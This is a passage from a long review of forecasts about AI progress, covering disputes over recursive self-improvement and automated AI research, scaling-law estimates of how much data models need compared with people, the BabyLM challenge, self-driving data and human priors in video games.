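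He expects this speed because a brain-like system would have to reach human level on its own, and the same process would then keep improving it. A model that imitates people quickly reaches their level but then has little left to copy. The jump would not require AI to do AI research, although that could shorten it.

A commenter on the essay argues for a slower transition. Researchers would probably build a crude version of the method first, run it on a much larger cluster and combine it with language models. That system could then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes says a slow transition needs some obstacle that holds the method back after it becomes useful, and that he can't think of one. But early versions of new technologies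 usually run into obstacles nobody foresaw, so the slower transition seems more likely.

Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000. Beyond the next decade, Bouchard thinks nobody can say whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away. Near-certainty about the next few years is hard to reconcile with that uncertainty, or with Bouchard's remark about learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Having to solve all six problems does make early success less likely, but nobody could calculate by how much.

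Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if AGI needs a new method, the wait could be short. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a simple version, if $a$ years have passed since the last major advance, the chance of waiting more than another $t$ years is

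$$P(T>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that it comes sooner is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same calculation gives a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within about five years. The rule does not account for whether the next advance would supply what is missing, or for how many advances AGI needs. It is too crude for a real forecast, but it shows that needing a new method is no reason to assume a delay of decades.

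### Whether the gap is as large as it looks

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche argues that both Byrnes and Bouchard misunderstand the gap between human and machine learning, which he attributes mostly to unfair comparisons and to choices about how to train models. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but she has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move and how people behave. A driving program that starts with random parameters has to learn all of that too. Once a language model has extensive prior knowledge, it can often learn a new notation from a single example.

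Size also matters, since the brain has many more connections than current models have parameters, and larger networks need less data. Laboratories have also had little reason to use less text, because adding more was usually cheaper than learning more from each page. Knoche cites work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write new documents based on related ones and added these to its training data. On question-answering tests, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought, but it took extra compute.

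Knoche agrees with Byrnes that the brain probably has a learned model of the world for trying out actions before taking them, and that today's language models lack one. Each imagined attempt saves a real one but takes computation, so he expects that training an AGI will need at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming card could provide. Against Bouchard, he argues that researchers already know roughly what the remedies are and mainly need to combine them and scale them up. This is still largely a prediction, because although the remedies have worked in games and in fairly small models, he acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated a world model general enough for the range of tasks that language models do.

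Byrnes replied in the comments that he based the gaming-card estimate mainly on how much computation the brain does, so a smaller data gap would not refute it. He conceded that the brain might in principle resemble an enormous language model, but he thinks the brain's circuits and constant learning make this unlikely.

He also said that he had never meant to compare a teenager's driving lessons with all of a car company's data. His claim was that no known general-purpose algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have used it, because this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

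Knoche replied that such a network might be too big for a car's computer. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving experience. That is far less driving experience than today's systems have had, but far more than the 30 hours in Byrnes's test.

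## The case that automating AI research will be slow

AI research could stay hard to automate even if models keep improving quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept that AI already helps researchers and will take over more of their work. But they do not expect runaway acceleration, because they think many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the models, so better models cannot remove them.

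### AI as normal technology

Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027, and many readers see the two as opposites. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, and they expect it to change work just as deeply and about as slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators without changing the rest of the factory, which didn't work. Electric power can go anywhere in a building, but it took about 40 years to learn to use this and to lay factories out around the assembly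 line.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which surprised Scott Alexander of AI 2027. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that an AI system can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. Narayanan gives the example of new medicines, which often need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. He therefore thinks self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate developments, none of which implies any other.

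Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people at many tasks. They predict that it won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people. Alexander objected that there is no reason to think evolution made people nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends mostly on training and tools rather than biology, and that better AI is one of those tools.

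Most of these arguments are about how fast AI changes the world, which is a separate question from how fast AI research goes. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this distinction explicitly. A laboratory that uses its own models for its own research needs no clinical trials and few outside customers, and its staff know the models' weaknesses better than anyone. The slow spread of electricity is therefore a poor guide to how fast such a laboratory can put AI to use. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models so capable that the supposed limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

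In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but by July 2026 Narayanan was calling self-improvement achievable in the lab. He may have meant something modest, in which a model suggests many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the old practice of having a program try out different training settings. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a far larger achievement, but a company could describe either one as recursive self-improvement.

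### Capability and reliable use

An agent that scores 70% on a test might solve the same 70% of the tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could safely give the consistent agent the tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the erratic one did. Narayanan says none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguishes these cases. The group therefore measured how consistent agents were, how well they coped with small changes in their environment, whether they could tell that they had failed, and how much harm their failures caused. Among models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

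He concludes that, for now, an agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. An agent in charge of a laboratory's largest training runs would need all three.

Most research is more forgiving than that. A failed small experiment wastes some computing time, and a laboratory can run an agent ten times and keep the best result. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan himself said that agents work better where errors do little harm. But repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which is best, and an analysis with a subtle mistake can look just like a sound one. People also intervened often in OpenAI's longer agent tasks, which suggests that reliability is still a problem.

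### Feedback from the world

Narayanan thinks that AI, including self-driving cars and agents that book travel, will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. This limits the speed of progress, because companies have to wait for failures to happen and many people don't want to be test subjects. Cotra replied that models might learn general skills from code, games, simulations and use inside AI companies, then apply them elsewhere with little extra training. She worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so the world will have seen few warning signs before a very flexible system arrives.

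Narayanan also told Cotra what would change his mind. Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. He would find an agent that could reliably plan a wedding "super convincing", even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra gave the example of AI companies letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money, and Narayanan said this would change many of his views. AI companies have moved in this direction in 2026 but have not yet gone that far, since people still set the research goals.

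In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically. They expected this to hold until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with other systems at least as well as top people. Narayanan and Kapoor think building strong AGI would itself require real-world feedback. Their opponents expect progress towards it to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research.

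Parts of the statement now look wrong. Both camps expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that could not work autonomously for long, but the OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for days. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled also suggests a larger speed-up than the statement implied. Both camps also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science independently. AI has since made major discoveries in mathematics, but on problems that people had already posed and in a field that needs no physical experiments. The prediction could still hold for the rest of science.

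The computer scientist Peter Bentley makes a more practical objection in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026). He argues that a system that designs a better successor must also train it, improve the hardware, and test the result exhaustively in real settings. Chip factories take years to build, and a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses may take tens of thousands of uses to find.

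People who expect rapid progress reply that early rounds of self-improvement could run on existing chips. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, better research taste can speed up progress without new hardware, though people dispute whether there would be enough compute. They can also answer the objection about testing with Cotra's point that a company's own staff and agents provide plenty of real use. Bentley's point about testing looks stronger now that the attack on Hugging Face has led OpenAI to pause some of its training. But that pause lasted only two weeks, and preventing an acceleration would take many such delays or much longer ones.

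### The work that remains

As AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it can't do take up a larger share of the remaining time. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide software work into three parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it if it fails. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code, but that was only about a third of the total to begin with.

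Skeptics' best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. Each release may have contained more than before, so 30% could understate the gain. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's report that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

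The comparison with AI research is imperfect. An internal experiment has no customers, so the delivery layer involves less work, although people still review the code. If Favaro and Clark are also right that setting direction is a small part of the work, AI could do much more of a researcher's job than of a typical software engineer's.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI won't shrink the part of the work that consists of making decisions. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every company can use it to do so, and it no longer gives anyone an advantage. People then compete on harder decisions. This is a good reason to expect continued demand for engineers, but a weaker reason to expect slow research, because if every laboratory gave the same decision to AI, all of them could move faster even though none would gain on its rivals.

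They add that society can keep people accountable through law and professional norms, even if AI could do the whole job. That could slow automation, but whether it does depends on what governments and companies decide, and a laboratory that feared falling behind would have a strong incentive to remove people from the process.

The last argument is that AI does much better at tasks whose results a program can check. Narayanan expects self-improvement to help with measurable qualities such as speed and efficiency, and calls creativity the clearest example of something nobody knows how to check. In July 2026 he thought language models were nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated problems, although he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. He suspects that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, which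 is why sleeping on a problem can help, and that current models can't do this.

The Navier–Stokes proof came about two months later. Finding a proof can take a great deal of invention even though a computer can check the result, so the claim about Eureka moments now looks doubtful for mathematics. It remains plausible for choosing which AI experiments are worth running, where there is no quick way to check the answer. Narayanan presented his ideas about creativity as hypotheses, and his group has begun testing agents on research problems with unpublished solutions.

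### Why experts disagree about the same evidence

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters for a day and a half. Kapoor attended. Toner and colleagues report that those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levelled off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, four of which the report describes.

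| Model | How automation proceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the work, and faster progress removes each bottleneck | Productivity reaches 10, 100 and then 1,000 times that of people alone, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the gains are too small to keep compounding | Research becomes highly automated, but AI's abilities level off fairly early |
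| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some tasks, such as coding, but not others, such as devising research programmes | The tasks left to people keep progress at a manageable pace |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process brings smaller and smaller gains as the other parts take up more of the total time. Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich is an example of it, while their claim that people move on to harder decisions fits the expanding pie model. AI's share of the work rises in all four models, at least at first, so a company's report that AI writes most of its code is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

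A central disagreement is whether the tasks AI has already taken over resemble those that remain. People who expect fast progress think automating some tasks helps automate the rest. Those who expect slow progress think AI began with the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, and will soon run out of them. The participants also disagreed about whether AI that could do AI research would be good at much else. If it learned new tasks from little data, or could practise them in simulation, its effects could spread quickly. If each field required a lot of new data or a long series of real experiments, governments would have some time to respond.

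Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter soon, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. In 2025, for example, leading models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. One side could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the other as a problem with software tools that developers would soon fix. Similarly, if no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or research may not have reached it yet. The hardest tasks, such as setting a laboratory's strategy, may also provide little evidence until shortly before full automation. Still, the participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one.

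They also wanted better measurements, including of how fast AI research itself was progressing. METR's November 2026 estimate provides this kind of evidence, and is more useful than another figure for AI's share of the code. It is evidence against the view that AI would barely affect the pace of progress. But a doubling could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain that fades as the work left to people takes up more of the time. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the faster models made the next speed-up easier.

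## How much data people and models need

A new line of research offers few examples to learn from, so the speed of automated research depends partly on how well AI learns from scarce data. The usual evidence that it learns badly is that a leading model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads a few hundred million words by adulthood. But this gap also reflects what people take in besides words, what they inherit through evolution, the size of the brain, and how much each learner knows at the end.

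### Counting the words

People differ a lot in how much language they hear. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that children surrounded by talk hear up to about a million words a month, and that children who hear little get a tenth of that. Keen readers add roughly 10 million words a year. Patel assumes an average of 2,000 words an hour, which he calculates comes to about 200 million by adulthood.

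Meta trained its open model Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, or about 30 trillion words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token.

| Person aged 20 | Words so far | How many times more the model had |
|---|---|---|
| Heard little language | 30 million | 1,000,000 |
| Heard a lot of language | 200 million | 150,000 |
| Heard a lot and read two or three books a week | 400 million | 75,000 |

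Older estimates are lower because training collections used to be smaller. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), for instance, gives a difference of 1,000 to 10,000 times.

None of these ratios directly measures sample efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. The model also learned medicine, law and dozens of languages from the 30 trillion words, which is more than any one person knows. A model may need far less text than it received to learn some skills.

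### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in over 50 times as much data through sight as a large model's training text contains. He multiplies 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and by 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. The model's text, at ten trillion tokens of two bytes each, comes to 20 terabytes.

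LeCun's rate per fibre is probably too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. Across roughly a million fibres, that is 10 bits a second each, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene. With the lower rate, and if the second eye adds only 20% to the data from the first, LeCun's ratio of visual data to text falls from 57 to about 4. If the text is increased to 40 trillion tokens, the ratio falls to about 1. By age 12, the child would have received around 300 terabytes of visual data, compared with 80 terabytes for that text.

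Even this probably overstates what a child can learn from, since most of what people see barely changes from one moment to the next. Patel converts sensory experience into the tokens a model might use and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, hundreds of times less than the text models are trained on. Whether people need less data than models therefore depends almost entirely on how one counts sensory experience.

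Patel's example of blind people is better evidence. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, so people born blind become just as intelligent on less than 1% of the usual amount. Deafblind people take in even less. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading probably get far fewer than 200 million words. He and Byrnes draw on common knowledge rather than a measured comparison, but it is hard to see how the volume of sensory data could explain human learning if people can lose nearly all of it and still learn.

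The kind of experience could still matter. Blind and deafblind people handle objects, move around, and communicate with people who respond to them. Frank lists this kind of interaction, along with the way the senses connect words to things, among the possible reasons children need so little data. A few hours of acting on the world and observing the results might teach more than terabytes of passive viewing, and the evidence from blind people doesn't rule this out.

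### What evolution could have supplied

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, which would fill 5 terabytes at one byte each, or nearly 7,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, so the genome is too small to store the strength of each one.

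But a useful prior can be very small. The genome might specify which brain regions connect to which, what a baby finds rewarding, or an expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Each takes little space to encode and could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Patel's argument therefore limits how large the inherited prior can be, but is little evidence of how useful it is.

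Experiments on language models show that a compact source can supply a helpful prior. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained a model on grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. Every sequence used a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict later ones. A short program can generate endless such sequences. After 160 million tokens of them, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model that started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The gain is tiny compared with a ratio of 150,000, but it came from a prior that contains no facts about the world.

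### How much data a larger model would save

Size is the easiest difference to put a number on, because researchers have measured how a model's error depends on it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, worked out from the results how best to balance size and data, and then trained a larger model called Chinchilla accordingly. They also fitted a scaling law to the results:

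$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much data an infinitely large model would save. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A developer with a fixed budget gets the lowest error when a 1% increase in parameters would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data, which happens when

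$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the two add up to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can therefore train on a smaller amount of data, $D'$, until its data term alone equals that sum:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

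With the 2022 constants, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, the saving is a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, give a factor of 7.1. Patel's figure of about 10 is a little high, but his conclusion holds. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large version would have needed about 190 billion tokens, several hundred times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. Patel guesses that the brain is 20 times larger than today's leading models. Making a model 20 times larger would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.

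These savings apply when the original model split its compute well between size and data. Many developers deliberately make models smaller than that, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models now train on around 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of the recommended 20. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the size term in the corrected formula is more than five times the data term, which implies that an infinitely large model could reach the same error with about 180 times less data. Much of the apparent data inefficiency of small commercial models therefore comes from developers choosing a small size to save money.

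An infinitely large model is also far outside the range that anyone has tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice on how to split compute, but that advice concerns balanced models. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the formula is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. Raising the sum of the size and data terms to a power improves the fit. Two models with equal error still have equal sums, so the derivation above works unchanged with the new exponents. Across the four sets they fitted, the saving ranges from 2.6 to 8.6 times, so the correction gives no reason to expect more from size.

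The formula describes transformers trained with standard settings to predict mostly fresh text, so it can't show what a different way of training would achieve. Changing the network's design, its training objective or how it reuses data would change the constants and perhaps the formula itself. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The figures support this, but they don't show whether the cause is a better learning algorithm, a better prior or richer experience.

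### Models trained on child-sized collections

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, restricts training data to encourage better methods. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. They can use the organisers' mixture of transcribed talk to children, other conversation, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, or put together their own. Since 2025 a model may see at most 1 billion words, including repeats, or 100 million in the harder track. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the 2026 edition, which adds a track that combines several languages.

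The main grammar test gives the model pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and their pooled judgements score 96%. The gap between models and people is therefore fairly small for common grammar, and most of the models' learning happens in the first 10 million words.

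Rarer constructions are much harder for the models. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Models trained on 10 million words do barely better than chance on tests of this kind, and training on 50 million doesn't help. Several studies find that children process grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing around 50 million words. The models also go through their text several times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

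Training models on text that resembles what children hear makes little difference. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children got the same overall grammar score as models trained on Wikipedia. Presenting easy material first, as parents and schools do, has rarely helped either. Adding pictures hasn't worked so far. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that no team in the 2024 picture track beat the organisers' own models. But captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so this is weak evidence that the senses don't matter.

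The most successful BabyLM entries changed the network or its training task. The 2024 winner, for example, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 2025 100-million-word track beat that winner.

Progress in 2026 has been slow too. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public ranking for the 10-million-word track on 8 September. The top model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, and the best model from any other team averaged 41.80. The leading entries scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5%, and between 17% and 29% on tracking where objects had moved. The top model came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University. The system first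 built a model that scored 42.02, then ran experiments to explain that model's behaviour and used the findings to gain the last 0.23 points.

Models trained on this little text also can't reliably learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, so Charpentier and colleagues, who had hoped to test them that way, had to fine-tune them instead. They cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the internal mechanism for this in-context learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 10 to 20 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. This gap is large but far smaller than 150,000-fold, which shows how much the comparison depends on the skill.

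These results can't show what a large laboratory could do with only as many words as a child encounters. Testing that would take far more compute per word. The organisers' text models have about 30 to 120 million parameters, while the brain has roughly one million to three million times as many synapses.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be close to the number of words a person encounters in a lifetime, and as much computation as would help. With standard settings, making the models larger or repeating the text more soon stopped improving results. The models began to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So the scaling law's prediction that a larger model always does better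 fails in practice when text is scarce.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Larger models then kept improving, and the best one matched a standard model trained on 2.1 times as much text. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched a standard model trained on 3.75 times as much text. By fitting curves to their results, they estimated the limit at 5.2 times.

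Other methods reuse text more directly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as useful as training on an equal amount of new text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, the 2025 document-writing method that Knoche cites, first searches the collection for pairs of documents on similar subjects. A second model then learns to write one document in each pair from the other. Yang and colleagues tested this method by training models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens.

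| Method | Gain from the same real text | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes | Nearly as good as four times as much text | About the same as training on four times as much text |
| High weight decay and a larger model | 2.1 times in practice, 2.3 at the limit | A model up to 140 times the usual size for that much text |
| Averaging several models | 3.75 times in practice, 5.2 at the limit | Five large models, each making many passes |
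| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 60% of the improvement from 20 times as much text | Document search, a second model and the writing of new text |
| Cellular automata first | 1.4 to 1.6 times faster learning | 160 million computer-generated tokens |

Most of these methods use more computation to make up for having less data. Going by the training settings that Kim and colleagues generally used, each of the five models made about 16 passes over the text, so training all five took about 80 times as much computation as training one for a single pass. Running the final model can take much less computation. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate eight others of the same size, it kept 83% of the benefit of using all eight. Cellular automata are an exception, since they reduce both the text and the computation needed for training.

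The gains can be larger when researchers train a pretrained model further. Kim and colleagues trained one on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, and an averaged ensemble of eight versions slightly outscored a single model trained on 73 billion. But they tuned their own method and left the standard one at its published settings, so the comparison favors their method.

If the saving from an infinitely large model and the maximum saving from averaging multiplied, they would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 37, lowering a ratio of 150,000 to about 4,000. The real combined saving would probably be smaller, because both rely on extra size. Kim and colleagues also tested averaging on at most 1.6 billion tokens when training models from scratch, though their fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more data. Known methods would therefore leave most of the raw gap. Some of what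 remains presumably reflects the models' much wider knowledge.

Byrnes doubts that repeated passes belong in this comparison. He argues that a person who replays a memory while awake mostly stops attending to the world, so the replay takes the place of new experience. But the brain also replays experiences during sleep, so people, like Kim and colleagues' models, may get some of their data efficiency by using more computation on each experience.

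### Learning to drive

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel also argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. This comparison combines differences in what the learner already knew, how large its network is, and how many miles it had to learn from.

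A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which is around 7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, or 70 times as long. Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, which is about 3,600 times as long at the same speed. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but is too high for Waymo's road miles, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Counting only the teenager's hours of driving, instead of all waking hours, raises both ratios nearly 5,000-fold, to several hundred thousand for Waymo and more than 16 million for Tesla.

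The cars' mileage is a poor measure of training data because most of the driving is uneventful and may have taught the system little. The companies also need huge mileages to find and fix faults that appear once in a million miles. A teenager who has just passed a driving test doesn't have to meet that standard, so a fair comparison would use the amount of data a machine needs to drive as well as a new driver.

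The network has to run inside the car, which limits its size. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is a guess, the brain is about 3,000 times larger. The car's network is therefore like the small commercial language models, which the scaling law predicted would need 180 times as much data as a very large model. Nobody knows whether driving follows the same law. If it does, the car's hardware could explain a large part of the difference in how much data the car and a human driver need.

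A company could separate these causes by training networks of many sizes, including some too large to run in a car, on the same number of hours of driving data and testing them all in the same simulator. Repeating this with and without earlier training on general video would show how much prior experience reduces the driving data needed. If large networks with that earlier training still drove worse than a new human driver, that would be the best evidence that the learning method itself is worse.

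### Measuring the algorithmic part

The same approach would work for language and other skills. Frank argues that much of the apparent gap between children and models may come from unequal tests, because researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models complicated ones. He wants both to take the same tests. Training a model on exactly what one child sees and hears would be the most direct experiment, but he notes that the existing collections of recordings are far too small.

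Adults and pretrained models would be easier to compare. Researchers could invent a programming language, like Tarn earlier, and teach it to experienced programmers and to models that write other languages equally well. Both would get the same manual and exercises, then be tested on new kinds of problem without the manual. The researchers would compare how many exercises each learner had needed to reach the same score. Without the manual, a model could succeed only if it had stored the language in its parameters, so in-context learning wouldn't hide the difference in how much practice people and models need.

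They would repeat this with larger and larger models, letting each one spend as much computation on every exercise as its training method could use. If the number of exercises needed fell to the human level, model size and compute would explain the gap. If it levelled off at 100 times the human number, a better learning algorithm would have to reduce it roughly 100-fold, provided the two groups had begun with equally useful knowledge.

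Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment is a step in this direction, because it started from a pretrained model and reused scarce data heavily. But the scarce data still came to 4 billion tokens, about 15 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood, and the experiment had no human participants.

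## Learning unfamiliar games and puzzles

Games allow a more direct comparison of human and machine learning than language does, because researchers can invent a game that nobody has played and count the actions each learner needs to win it. In well-known games, machines seem to learn far more slowly than people. As Knoche notes, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of human play and then played itself for 13,300 years to reach the top league, while a person can become competitive in well under a year. But people already know useful things when they start a new game, for example that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad.

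### What people already know about games

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that kept the underlying structure and goal but removed different kinds of familiar information. For each version they recruited 120 people online, who had to work out the goal for themselves.

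| What the version hid or changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes |
| What each object is | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces can support or be climbed by the figure | 4.7 minutes |
| What objects mean, with coins and ice cream now deadly | 6.1 minutes |
| Which surfaces are usable and which ones are alike | 7.6 minutes |
| What each object is and where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
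| All of these visual cues | 20 minutes |

Players relied most on the very general assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months, long before they can quickly recognise particular ones. When all the visual cues were missing, players moved around almost at random and died about 40 times on average, up from three. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

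The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller one to a reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity. It needed about 4 million actions, while people needed 3,000. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable did not significantly affect the program, because it started with no such knowledge. It took about twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike. Its network applied the same pattern detectors across the whole screen, so the assumption that similar things look alike was built in.

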